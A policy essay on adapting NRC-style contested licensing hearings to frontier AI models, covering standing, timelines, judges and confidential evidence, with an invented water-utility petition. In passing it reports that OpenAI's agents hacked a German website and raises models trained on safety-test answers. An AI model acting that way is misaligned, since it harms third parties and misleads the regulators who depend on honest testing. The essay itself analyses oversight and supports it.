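The most obvious objection is that hearings are slow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. If a contested case had begun that day on the NRC's new Standard track, the decision would be due on May 23, 2027. The company would probably have moved on to another model by then. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the AI governance group Fathom, argues that AI moves too fast for any law to keep up. In comments that Capitol Releases published, he favors a competitive market of independent verifiers over a fixed set of perfect rules.

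The people most frightened of AI also have reasons to dislike slow procedures. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect AI to be able to train more powerful successors by itself as early as summer 2027. Hashim calls even the 18-month wait for most of the SAFE AI Act a very long time. A hearing before release could also come too late if the danger begins inside the company. The MONITOR Act requires approval for release, so a developer might already be using a model to build the next one while the public argued about it.

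But delaying a new model is not a drawback in the same way as delaying a power plant, because many people who want AI licensing, including some who run AI companies, also want AI development to go more slowly. If the law made developers wait 60 to 90 days anyway, public participation during that period would not lengthen the wait, just as reactor hearings added no delay when they finished before the NRC staff's review. Even the NRC's shortest hearing track takes 147 days, though, so to fit in that period a hearing would have to be much faster than any the NRC has planned, or cover the developer's general safety practices before a particular model was ready.

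An order to stop using a dangerous model, however, should take effect before any public hearing, because otherwise the model would keep running until the hearing ended. The NRC can already make some changes to a reactor's license first and hear objections afterward.

### Rivals

There are so few frontier developers that each has an obvious reason to slow down the others. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. For a company of that size, a few months' lead over a competitor could be worth far more than the legal fees needed to gain it.

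Drug companies have used public procedures in this way. Makers of brand-name drugs have often petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over safety questions about cheaper generic versions that were close to approval. In 2007 Congress told the FDA not to delay an approval because of such a petition unless a delay was necessary to protect public health, but the petitions continued. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions*, found that the agency denied 92 percent of those filed between 2011 and 2015.

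A developer's competitors may be its best-informed critics, though excluding them would be the easiest way to keep commercial disputes out of licensing hearings. An engineer at a rival lab can probably tell whether a safety test was too easy. In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940), a radio station opposed a license for a competitor in Dubuque, Iowa. The Supreme Court held that losing business to a competitor was not in itself a reason to refuse the license. It still let the station appeal, because a rival might be the only one with enough at stake to point out the agency's mistakes. An AI law could likewise let rivals raise safety problems but not complaints about competition.

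Five rival companies that all need approvals from the same regulator might also decide not to challenge one another's applications. A hearing without public intervenors would then have no critics.

### Scarce expertise

Hearings would take up the time of staff who should be testing models. The Institute for Security and Technology argued that the strength of a federal plan for testing models before release would depend on CAISI having enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Suppose five developers each release four models a year and someone contests every release. Under its new rules, the NRC expects an average reactor case to take an applicant about 3,025 hours. If each AI case took the regulator that long, the 20 cases would occupy about 34 full-time staff for a year. Many would have to be specialists whom AI companies would also like to hire.

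Outsiders can take up experts' time, but they can also contribute expertise, as the Union of Concerned Scientists did in the hearing on emergency cooling. Many people at universities and nonprofits know how to test AI models, and some of them would examine an application without pay. That helps only if most of the objections are worth an expert's time. The regulator would need a quick way to reject the rest, and experience with nuclear licensing suggests that any such filter will also reject a few good ones.

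### Who would turn up

People who attend public meetings are rarely typical of the public. Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick studied the minutes of housing meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns for *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019). Speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male and homeowners. The people who might have lived in the proposed housing were mostly absent, and only about 15 percent of comments supported it. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor, argues in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that extra government procedures often help well-organized interests block things, and do less for legitimacy than lawyers think. An AI hearing could have the same bias, because a patient whom a new model would help in two years is unlikely to know that the hearing matters.

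Written comments can be even less representative. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for views on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million were fake. AI has since made it much easier to produce comments that all look different. It should also help volunteers work through long applications, so it could make objections better as well as more numerous.

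Unrepresentative attendance at hearings would be a serious problem if the regulator counted supporters and opponents, but less of one if it judged evidence, since a flaw in a safety test is real whoever points it out. The September poll also suggests that people worried about AI are not a fringe, although general fear of the technology is weak evidence of what people would think of a particular license. If Congress wants to know what risks the public considers acceptable, it would do better to commission surveys or convene a representative panel than to rely on whoever comes to a hearing.

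### National security

The remaining objection is that a hearing could help other countries. To decide whether a model is safe to release, a regulator may need to know how well it can break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon, and a public account of the tests might help the wrong people. The administration sees AI largely as a race with China. In September, President Trump responded to the AI companies' calls to slow down by writing, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Industry also has a commercial concern about disclosure. In *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, published in the Washington Examiner, Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice objected that even audits could put developers' trade secrets at risk.

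The danger of disclosing some evidence is a good reason to keep that evidence out of public view, but a weaker reason to exclude the public altogether. Much of what people would want to argue about is safe to discuss, such as whether the company followed its own safety plan, reported its incidents promptly or gave its auditors enough time. Nuclear technology was at least as sensitive in the 1950s, only a few years after the weapons program, yet Congress responded to the secret safety report on the Fermi reactor by requiring more hearings.

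## How would a contested hearing on an AI license work?

If Congress passed the MONITOR Act with a sentence borrowed from section 189a, anyone whose interest a license might affect could ask for a hearing before a model's release. Much of the NRC's procedure would carry over easily. Written testimony, automatic exchange of documents and questions from judges would suit a dispute about a safety test as well as one about a flood estimate. The procedure would fail where it relies on a reactor's fixed site, detailed safety rules and several years of construction.

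### Who could object

The NRC can presume that people within 50 miles of a reactor have standing because an accident there would reach them first. Harm from a frontier model could occur anywhere. If a small chance of catastrophe counts as an injury, as it does for a reactor's neighbors, everyone in the country can contest every model. But almost nobody can do so before a model's release if petitioners have to show that it is likely to hurt them personally. Causation is also harder to show. A damaged reactor contaminates nearby land directly, but many AI harms require a criminal to misuse the model, and courts are reluctant to trace an injury to a company when it also depends on a stranger's decision.

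Righetti and colleagues defend the NRC's approach on the principle that the most affected people should have the most say. That principle doesn't help much with AI licenses, because an engineered virus would threaten the farmer and a protester 500 miles away equally.

Some people could show a concrete injury. The owner of the German website that OpenAI's agents hacked, for example, would have a good claim to contest a license for the next version of those agents. An injury shared with everyone else can also count. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state sue over climate change because it was losing its own coastline. But a regulator that admitted only parties with such injuries would hear mostly about harms that had already happened.

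Congress could drop the injury requirement and rely on the contention rule to screen petitions. Patent law has a similar system. Since 2012, anyone except a patent's owner has been able to ask the Patent Office to cancel it through inter partes review, without showing any injury. The office can take the case only if the petitioner has a reasonable likelihood of winning on at least one point, and it normally has to decide within a year of taking it. High fees discourage casual petitions. An AI regulator that charged nothing could get thousands of petitions, many of them written with AI. It could at least combine the duplicates, as the NRC does by making petitioners who sponsor the same contention choose one representative.

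The government could also name the objectors in advance. The European Union has its member states designate nonprofit groups that can sue on behalf of consumers. In the United States, the organizations that signed the September letter published by ARI would be obvious candidates. They include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety. Designation would keep the number of parties manageable, but the government would be choosing its own critics. A local group with a strong objection would have to persuade a designated organization to raise it.

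States have lawyers, investigators, money for experts and a duty to protect their residents. The NRC doesn't make a state prove standing when a reactor is within its borders, and an AI law could extend that exemption to every state, since every state has people and computer networks that a model could harm. But attorneys general are politicians, and some would contest licenses for publicity while others would leave their states' technology companies alone.

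A public advocate would be a government office whose job is to argue against the application. Most states already have a similar office to represent consumers in electricity rate cases. The ban on paying NRC intervenors wouldn't stop Congress from funding such an office for AI. It could hire specialists and keep them on staff between cases, which volunteers can't do. But politicians can close an office they dislike. New Jersey set up a Department of the Public Advocate in 1974, abolished it in 1994, revived it in the 2000s and abolished it again in 2010.

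The best arrangement is probably to have a permanent advocate in every case, give states automatic standing, and admit anyone else who raises a contention the others have missed. People admitted without an injury still couldn't appeal to federal court, because Congress can waive the injury requirement for an agency's hearing but not for a federal court. After Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit, challenged a stem-cell patent at the Patent Office, an appeals court refused in 2014 to hear its case because the patent had not injured it. Many opponents of an AI license would be unable to appeal for the same reason.

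### What they could object to

A contention tests an application against a written requirement. The NRC's rules contain many such requirements, such as the limit of 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit on fuel tubes in an accident. As of early December 2026, no binding federal standard for frontier models was nearly as precise.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several recent state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly, and argues that this is no longer enough. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers catastrophic risks, which it defines partly by whether a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But each company chooses its own tests and thresholds. In a hearing based on this law, a petitioner could argue that a developer had broken its own safety plan, which would be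 a precise and useful complaint, but not that the plan was too weak. Such hearings would also give companies a reason to write vague plans.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer. Developers that sign it agree to assess four kinds of risk:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,
- loss of human control over the model,
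- cyberattacks, and
- harmful manipulation of people.

A board could easily decide whether a report had left one of these out, but would find it much harder to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, because the code lets each developer set its own criteria.

American legislators could write a similar list. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that frontier models already posed real cybersecurity risks, that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come soon after. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting CAISI set limits on the growth of models' abilities and, as Hashim and colleagues report, require specified levels of human oversight. A numerical limit would be a good basis for a contention if the parties agreed on how to measure abilities.

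Engineers can calculate a reactor's fuel temperature conservatively, so that the real temperature should be lower. Tests of an AI model's dangerous abilities tend to underestimate them. If ten testers fail to get a model to plan an attack, a more skilled attacker might still succeed, perhaps after retraining the model. The NRC makes the applicant prove its safety case, and an AI law that did the same would have to say how much effort testers must make. Otherwise judges would have to invent a standard for each case.

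Written standards would protect developers too. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the department cited national security concerns without defining them. Undefined concerns are hard for a company, or anyone else, to argue against.

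The NRC's ban on challenging its regulations in a licensing case would need more thought before being applied to AI. The ban makes sense when the regulations rest on decades of experiments, but the first AI standards will probably contain mistakes that nobody notices until a new model exposes them. An AI law could keep the ban but require the regulator to review the standards every year. It could also let a board refer a serious problem to the regulator immediately.

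### An invented petition

In a hypothetical case, Congress has required a license for each model release, and the regulator's standard requires a developer's safety report to assess "attacks on the control systems of water, power and gas networks." A developer applies to release a new model. Its report describes 11 tests of whether the model can break into office computers, steal passwords and write malicious software. An association of small-town water utilities objects that none of the tests involved the industrial controllers that run pumps and add chlorine.

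Under the contention rule in the NRC's *10 C.F.R. § 2.309*, the association's petition would have to pass six tests:

1. **Specific issue.** The association states that the report omits the required assessment of attacks on control systems. It would not be enough to say that the model is dangerous.
2. **Basis.** It explains that the chapter on cyberattacks lists every test the developer ran, and that none used an industrial controller.
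3. **Scope.** The case is about releasing this model, and the standard covers this kind of attack. A complaint that the developer's data centers use too much water would be outside the scope.
4. **Materiality.** The regulator must find that the report assesses every hazard in the standard before it can approve the release, so the omission could change the decision.
5. **Support.** The association cites the chapter and attaches a statement from a control engineer, who explains that attacking a pump takes different knowledge from breaking into an office network. It also cites a real attack from November 2023, when hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania.
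6. **Genuine dispute.** Because the complaint is about an omission, the association has to identify only what is missing and why the standard requires it.

The developer might answer that its general hacking tests cover control systems too, because a model that can't break into an office network is unlikely to reach a pump. This is a real dispute over what the standard requires, so a board should admit the contention.

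The association might not get much further. The developer could test the model on a few controllers, add a chapter to its report and ask the board to dismiss the contention as moot. This would still be a gain, because somebody would have run the test before the release. But if the association thought the new tests were too easy, it would have to file another contention and explain why. To do so, it would need to know how many attempts the testers made, how skilled they were and whether they had switched off the model's safeguards. Companies may not publish such details. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 as an example of informing the public, but that report is a redacted version.

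The farmer can't experiment on a reactor, but the association could pay a security researcher to test whether the developer's current public model can take over a spare controller. If that model came close, the result would be good evidence that the stronger model needed a proper test.

The petition would probably fail if the standard required only an assessment of "reasonably foreseeable catastrophic risks." The developer could reply that it had considered attacks on water systems and judged them unlikely. The association would then have to show, without having used the new model, that this judgment was unreasonable.

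### Who would judge

An AI regulator could easily find lawyers for its licensing boards. Technical members would be harder to find, because the few people who understand frontier models well often have ties to a developer. University researchers may depend on a company for grants or computing time. Scientists at the national laboratories know how to handle sensitive tests, but some of those laboratories also work with AI companies.

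Choosing judges for their knowledge of the hazard could reduce the problem. In the invented case, a control engineer and a computer security specialist could decide most of the important questions without having trained a frontier model. A virologist could sit on a case about biological weapons. Such a board might still misunderstand how testers draw out a model's capabilities, so at least one member should know machine learning.

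For that member, the settlement of the government's antitrust case against Microsoft is a useful model. In 2002 a federal court set up a committee of three software experts to check Microsoft's compliance and gave the committee access to the company's source code. Nobody who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year could serve, and members could not work for either for two years afterward. An AI law could use longer periods and require judges to sell their shares. Stricter rules would disqualify more people, and a federal salary of around $200,000 is already a small fraction of what AI companies pay their best researchers.

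More people could serve as judges if the job were part-time. The NRC has long called in part-time technical members, from universities and elsewhere, when a case needs their specialty. An AI panel could keep a list of perhaps 30 people, publish their financial interests and let each party object to a judge with a conflict of interest. It could also recruit from countries with their own AI testing institutes, although those judges would be difficult to use in cases involving classified evidence.

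### The timetable

Frontier models come out much faster than the NRC decides cases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, unveiled Mythos on April 7 and released Opus 4.7 on April 16. The table compares the intervals between these dates with the NRC's new hearing targets and with the wait in Amodei's plan.

| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos | 61 |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 70 |
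| Amodei's proposed wait | 60 to 90 |
| NRC Expedited track | 147 to 162 |
| NRC Focused track | 217 |
| NRC Standard track | 262 |

On the Standard track, the petition, answers and reply alone take 92 days, so even a 90-day wait would end before the board began considering whether to hold a hearing.

A regulator could fit a hearing into 90 days by allowing, for example, 15 days for petitions, 7 for answers, 8 for the ruling on admission and 60 for the hearing and decision. The board might manage this if the only issue was whether the developer had run a required test, but it would be much harder if the parties also had to argue about what the test should be. Volunteers would have about two weeks to read a long technical report before petitions were due. Gayed quotes the NRC's general counsel as saying that reactor hearings could begin "within a matter of weeks" after a board admits a contention,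 so 60 days for the rest of the case would be extremely fast.

Some models could be released before the hearing ends. If a company runs a model on its own servers, the regulator could approve it provisionally and withdraw the approval if the objectors win. The Atomic Energy Act allows something similar for a finished reactor with a combined license, which can start operating during a hearing if the NRC finds the interim operation safe. If a company plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the hearing would have to end before the release, because people who had downloaded the weights could keep using the model even if the regulator withdrew its approval.

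### Developer, training run or release

The timetable depends heavily on what the license covers. A developer might need a new license every few years if each license covers the developer itself, but several times a year if each covers a single training run or release.

| License covers | What people could challenge | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Security, testing methods, incident record | An unexpected ability in one model |
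| A training run | Protection of the computers, monitoring, planned limits | What the finished model can do |
| A release | Results of tests on the finished model | Use inside the company before release |

A developer license is the closest to a reactor license because it covers an organization that changes fairly slowly. A 262-day hearing would be tolerable, especially if an existing license stayed in force during renewal, as Indian Point's did.

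A hearing before a training run would come early enough to prevent dangers that arise inside the company. But the parties would have to argue about predictions, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The company would also have to reveal its plans months before its rivals could otherwise learn about them.

A release hearing would have the best evidence, but it could miss some of the most important models. *Scientific American* reported that Anthropic declined to release Mythos publicly, saying the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Under a law that required approval only for public releases, Anthropic would not have needed approval, even though it was already sharing the model with selected organizations. Congress could close part of this gap by treating any use outside the team that built the model as a release.

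These licenses could also work together. The slow hearing on the developer would settle which tests the developer must run and what results would stop a release. A fast hearing on each model would then cover only whether the developer had run the tests and the model had passed. Combined licenses for reactors already divide the questions this way. But the fast hearing would do little good if the tests in the developer's license had become outdated, as they easily could within a year.

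Updates raise a similar problem. According to Gayed, the NRC expects only 31 applications for power increases from all American reactors through 2032. A developer can change a model's instructions, safeguards or tools several times in a month. If each change needed a license amendment with a right to a hearing, amendments would take up most of the regulator's time.

The NRC lets plant owners make many changes without its approval, as long as the changes don't raise the chance of an accident more than minimally or make a new kind of accident possible. The FDA can approve in advance a company's plan for modifying an AI-based medical device, and the company can then make those changes without a new application. An AI license could combine the two ideas by listing permitted changes and requiring an amendment for any change that might raise a model's score on a dangerous-ability test by more than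 a set amount.

Version numbers and the amount of extra training would be poor tests of whether a change to a model counts as a license amendment. A company could call a new model an update, and an old model can become more dangerous without any more training if the company lets it run programs or control other software. In the hypothetical case, connecting the model to tools for programming industrial controllers should count as an amendment, even if the model stays the same.

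### Lighter ways to take part

Congress could also give the public a smaller role, the least expensive being the right to comment on general standards before the regulator adopts them. The water association could point out that a draft standard omitted control systems, and the correction would apply to every developer. But nobody could use these comments to catch a developer that later ignored the standard, and companies with full-time policy staff would probably write the most detailed ones.

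A more demanding rule would let people file written objections to a particular application and require the regulator to reply. In Britain, designated consumer groups can send the competition authority a "super-complaint" about a market, and the authority must publish a response with reasons within 90 days. Citizens Advice used this power in 2005 to complain about payment protection insurance, years before banks had to refund customers tens of billions of pounds for it. A similar rule for AI licenses would let outside researchers report a missing test without hiring a lawyer. It would be less useful when the company held the important evidence, because the objector would have no right to documents and no judge would check the regulator's reply.

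The regulator could also set up an expert advisory committee that meets in public, like the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Its members could question the developer and notice weak tests that ordinary readers would miss. Choosing which models to examine would be harder than choosing which reactors to examine. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC is concentrating its committee on safety-significant issues, including technologies that are "truly novel or noteworthy." That saves time when a company proposes another copy of a known reactor, but nearly every frontier model is new in some important way.

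Regulators can also ignore a committee's advice. In November 2020, ten of the eleven members of an FDA committee rejected the main evidence for the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, and the eleventh was unsure. The agency approved the drug in June 2021, and three members resigned. The public could at least see that the experts had disagreed with the agency, but patients could not appeal on the committee's behalf.

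A citizens' panel would bring together a few dozen randomly chosen people, let them hear from experts and ask for their recommendations. It would be good at questions that licensing boards exclude, such as how much risk people would accept in return for faster medical research. Britain's drug assessment body, NICE, set up a council of 30 members of the public in 2002 and asked it questions such as whether a patient's age should affect which treatments the health service pays for. In an AI case, though, a panel would be unlikely to notice a technical oversight, such as a pump controller that nobody had tested.

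Such a panel would have to meet before the regulator decided. Righetti and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's description of older nuclear siting as "decide, announce, defend," which would also describe a panel that met after the decision. Because a panel would take several weekends, it would suit a general standard better than a single release.

The most demanding of these options is a contested hearing limited to the developer's license. Objectors would get documents, testimony and a ruling, and they could challenge practices that affect every model. For example, a board could examine OpenAI's silence about the German website when the company's license came up for renewal. The board could also require the company to report future incidents promptly as a condition of the license.

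The water association could use such a hearing to get a test of industrial controllers written into the license. It would not get a hearing on whether the next model passed that test, so it would have to rely on the regulator to review the results and block the release if the model failed.

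## How much can a hearing do when the evidence is confidential?

The water association in the invented case could not judge the developer's tests without details that the developer wants to keep secret. Intervenors in reactor cases have long had the same problem. Most of a reactor application is public, but companies hold back commercial secrets, and the NRC withholds details that could help an attacker. The NRC can show intervenors some of this material, under stricter conditions when the material is more dangerous.

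### What the NRC keeps confidential

| Kind of information | Example | Who may see it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | A fuel supplier's method for calculating temperatures | People who promise in writing not to disclose it | Probable standing, and a need for the document |
| Other sensitive unclassified information | Detailed drawings of a plant's layout | The same | The same |
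| Safeguards Information | The number of guards and where they are posted | People who pass a background check | A need for it in a specific contention, and the expertise to use it |
| Classified information | Intelligence about likely attackers | People with a security clearance | A need for it in the case, and that access would not harm national security |

The NRC handles requests for the first two kinds in the same way, and its notices call both "sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information."

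Congress created the category of Safeguards Information in 1980 for security details that were too sensitive to publish but not secret enough to classify. Access requires relevant expertise, which matters a great deal to local groups. A farmer downstream of a plant could not see its guard schedule just by promising to keep it confidential, but a retired security officer working for the farmer might be able to.

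### How an intervenor gets access

Suppose an engineering firm owns the applicant's flood model, so the public version of the application leaves out how the model works. The farmer may need the omitted pages just to write a contention. When an application contains such material, the NRC includes with the hearing notice an order that explains how to request it. The NRC (2026) issued such an order in February for license changes at several plants, including Salem in New Jersey and Virgil C. Summer in South Carolina.

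Under the NRC's standard order, the farmer has only 10 days from the notice to request access, although the petition itself may not be due for 60 days. The request has to explain how the license could harm the farmer and why the public version is not enough. The NRC staff then have 10 days to decide whether the farmer is likely to have standing and has a real need for the pages. If they refuse, the farmer can ask a judge to overrule them, and if they agree, the engineering firm can object. The farmer has 25 days after getting the confidential pages to file a contention based on them.

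Getting access to Safeguards Information takes much longer, because each person who wants to see it has to submit fingerprints and pass a check of their criminal history and general reliability. The NRC's standard schedule has allowed about 180 days for this. A slow check could therefore take longer than the whole hearing stage under the 2026 rule.

The board usually issues a protective order before anyone receives the documents. The order lists the people who may see the material, sets rules for storing it and forbids them to discuss it with anyone else. When a witness has to talk about the material, the judges close the session to everyone the order does not cover. Afterward the board gives the parties its full decision and publishes a version with the confidential parts removed.

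When a case is closed to the public, a board can therefore give its reasons to the people who saw the evidence and tell everyone else little more than who won.

### What the November 2025 rule removed

A company that wants the NRC to withhold a trade secret has to apply under the regulation 10 CFR 2.390. Until November 2025, the NRC weighed five considerations for each request. The NRC's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025) removed the fifth, whether publication would probably cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position. The agency still considers whether the company has kept the information confidential, whether companies normally do so, whether the NRC received it in confidence and whether it is already public.

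The NRC cited a 2019 Supreme Court decision about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. A South Dakota newspaper had asked for data on food-stamp spending at individual stores, and the Court held that the government could withhold confidential business information without showing that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm.

The change is limited. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* points out that companies must still describe the harm that publication would cause, and that the NRC must still consider whether the public's right to know the reasons for a decision outweighs a company's competitive concerns. The law firm thought it notable that the agency had skipped public comment on a change that seemed to affect the public interest.

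The rule changes even less for intervenors, because it concerns what the NRC publishes, not what a party can see under a protective order. But anyone deciding whether to intervene has to start with the public version of the application. If companies withhold more than before, the farmer may not notice in the first 10 days that there is anything worth requesting.

### Diablo Canyon

The hardest dispute about secret evidence in a reactor case concerned used fuel at Diablo Canyon in California. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, wanted to store the fuel outdoors in steel and concrete casks. In 2002 San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local antinuclear group, and others asked for a hearing on what would happen if terrorists attacked the casks. The NRC refused to consider the effects of an attack in its environmental review because it thought an attack too remote and speculative. It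 issued the license in 2004.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that refusal two years later. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (Thomas, 2006), the court held that the agency could not make a blanket exclusion of attacks from its environmental reviews. The NRC had also argued that the subject was too sensitive for a public process. The court replied that the agency might have to keep its analysis secret but could still listen to the public.

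The NRC staff then wrote a short supplement to their environmental review. They had considered a large aircraft crash and attacks on the ground, and calculated that the nearest resident would receive less than 5 rem of radiation, the annual limit for nuclear workers under NRC rules. The supplement did not describe the attacks in enough detail for anyone outside the NRC to check that number.

The expert for Mothers for Peace thought that attackers could pierce a cask and set fire to the metal tubes around the fuel, spreading radioactive material over a wide area. Because the staff's dose estimate was so low, the group inferred that the staff had left this attack out. It asked to see the underlying studies in a closed hearing, where its lawyer and expert would be bound to secrecy.

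The Commission refused in January 2008. It ordered the staff to list their sources and give a legal reason for each one they withheld. It let the group argue that the review had ignored contaminated land and nonfatal illness, but not dispute which attacks were plausible.

In July the commissioners heard the remaining dispute in public. The group's press release, *Mothers for Peace and NRC Staff Face Off at NRC Hearing* (2008), called this highly unusual. According to a news report, *Nuclear Agency Weighs Attack Threat at Plants*, the staff's lawyer, Lisa Clark, told the commissioners that she could not discuss which attacks the staff considered credible. She added that the staff knew about the group's fire scenario and that it did not change their conclusion.

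The Commission ruled against the group by three votes to one in October. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2008) acknowledged that parties had seen classified material in a few earlier cases. One of these, decided in 1981, was about security at Diablo Canyon itself, and Mothers for Peace had been a party to it. The majority said those cases were different because they tested whether a facility met the NRC's security requirements, while this one was about an environmental review. It concluded that the risk of sharing the studies outweighed any benefit, even with a protective order. The commissioners said they had read the secret documents themselves and found the staff's choice of attacks reasonable.

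Gregory Jaczko, the dissenting commissioner, had asked the staff a technical question about the fire. They first told him the answer was Safeguards Information, and later admitted they could not answer without hiring a contractor. He also wrote that the commissioners had not set up a joint process for reviewing the secret documents and that he knew of no discussion among them about their findings. He proposed a closed session for people with clearances, limited to whether the staff's analysis covered the group's scenario.

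Jaczko's proposal seems better than the majority's decision. It would have put one narrow question to people who could understand the answer, and the NRC had already held closed hearings on equally sensitive subjects. The majority was right that every additional reader adds some risk of a leak. But the staff's answer to Jaczko suggests that secrecy also hid a gap in the staff's own expertise, which an opposing expert would probably have found quickly.

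The group went back to the Ninth Circuit and lost. Thomas (2011), in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC*, held that neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the environmental law required a closed hearing, so the Commission could decide whether to hold one. He relied on a 1981 Supreme Court case about a Navy site in Hawaii that could store nuclear weapons. In that case, the Court held that an agency may have to consider environmental effects without publishing its findings. Thomas doubted the NRC's claim that arguing about attack scenarios was impracticable, because the agency had ways to narrow contentions. But he accepted the danger of disclosure as a sufficient reason to refuse a closed hearing, even if the group's lawyer and expert already had the right clearances.

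The same court later applied the ruling to a high-containment biology laboratory in California. According to a summary by InforMEA, the court found that the Energy Department had examined the effects of a terrorist attack there closely enough.

The 2011 decision let the agency decide whether to hold closed hearings. If Congress copied section 189a into an AI law and promised only a "hearing," the regulator could probably refuse to show outsiders any sensitive evidence. To guarantee them access, Congress would have to require it explicitly and specify who qualifies.

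### What an AI hearing would need

In most reactor cases, attack scenarios are a side issue, and people can argue in public about floods, corroded steel or the owner's finances. In an AI case, a larger share of the important evidence would be sensitive.

| Evidence | What secrecy protects | What is usually public already |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Commerce and public safety | Nothing, unless the developer releases the weights |
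| Training methods | Mostly commerce | A general description |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Mostly public safety | Scores and summaries |
| Security arrangements | Commerce and public safety | General policies |
| Incident reports | Mostly the company's reputation, and public safety until it fixes the problem | Whatever the company or a journalist discloses |

Two sets of rules already require some publication. California's catastrophic-risk law, SB 53, makes large developers publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice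 send a full report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They publish a summary of it only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

Under SB 53, the company decides what to redact, whereas a company that wants to withhold something at the NRC needs the agency's permission. The NRC's approach would be better for an AI license, because the details a developer calls dangerous to disclose may also be the ones that embarrass it.

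Weights are the easiest item on the list to deal with, because nobody in the hearing needs a copy. An expert checking a test needs to run the model, perhaps with its safeguards switched off, but can do that on a computer that the developer or the government controls. A board should refuse any request for the weights, since one stolen copy could do more damage than the hearing could prevent.

Training methods would matter only in some cases, for instance if an intervenor suspected that a developer had trained its model on the answers to a safety test. Courts already know how to handle confidential evidence of this kind. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI over copyright arranged for their lawyers and experts to inspect its training data on a computer without internet access, in a secure room at the company's office.

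Developers already publish many test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used the model scored about 63 percent on average, compared with about 25 percent for those who had only the internet. Anyone can discuss those numbers, but to judge whether the trial was realistic, an expert would need to read the plans and the scoring guide, which nobody should publish.

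Nuclear weapons are a special case because the Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as classified from the start. The government has long held that this includes information people work out for themselves. A transcript in which a model gave useful advice on bomb design could therefore be classified as soon as the model produced it, and the company's own staff might need clearances to read it.

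A developer's security arrangements resemble Safeguards Information. The public can know that a company limits access to its weights, and SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. But a list of the employees who can copy the weights would help a spy. Outsiders would need the list only for a contention about theft, and it would be reasonable to require a background check before they saw it.

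The case for long-term secrecy is weakest for incident reports. A company may need a few weeks to fix a flaw before describing it, but after that, secrecy mostly protects the company. But California exempts the incident reports it receives from its public records law, and will publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027. A licensing board deciding whether to renew OpenAI's license, and the intervenors, would need the full report on the German website, with names and dates.

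### Protective orders

A protective order is usually enough for trade secrets. Courts routinely use them in cases between direct competitors, often with a rule that only outside lawyers and independent experts may see the most valuable documents. An AI board would need that rule when a rival developer intervened. The board should also bar the experts from working for a competitor for a year or two, because someone who has studied a training method can't forget it.

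People do break these orders. In 2006 an expert witness in lawsuits over the antipsychotic drug Zyprexa helped a lawyer outside the case obtain confidential documents belonging to the manufacturer, Eli Lilly. The lawyer passed them to *The New York Times*, which reported that the company had played down the drug's links to weight gain and high blood sugar. The expert later paid Lilly $100,000.

Either side can cite that case, because the order failed to keep the documents secret, but the documents described a danger that patients had good reason to want to know about. For an AI license, the difference between commercial and dangerous secrets is crucial, because money can compensate a company for a leaked trade secret but can't undo the publication of a recipe for a virus. Protective orders work by threatening punishment, so they are much better suited to protecting training methods than biological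 test results.

### Cleared experts

The regulator would need to decide before a case began whom it trusted with the dangerous material. The NRC has allowed 180 days for background checks, which would be too long for a 90-day hearing. An AI regulator could keep a list of perhaps 50 cleared specialists in fields such as virology, computer security and industrial control. An intervenor would pick one from the list, who would already have permission to read the evidence. The permanent public advocate could also have cleared staff.

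Britain has used a similar system for more than 25 years in its Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which hears deportation cases that rely on secret intelligence. A lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the person facing deportation. Once the advocate has seen the evidence, they generally need permission to discuss the case with that person. In a related kind of case in 2009, Britain's highest court ruled that people must be told enough about the allegations against them to give their advocates useful instructions.

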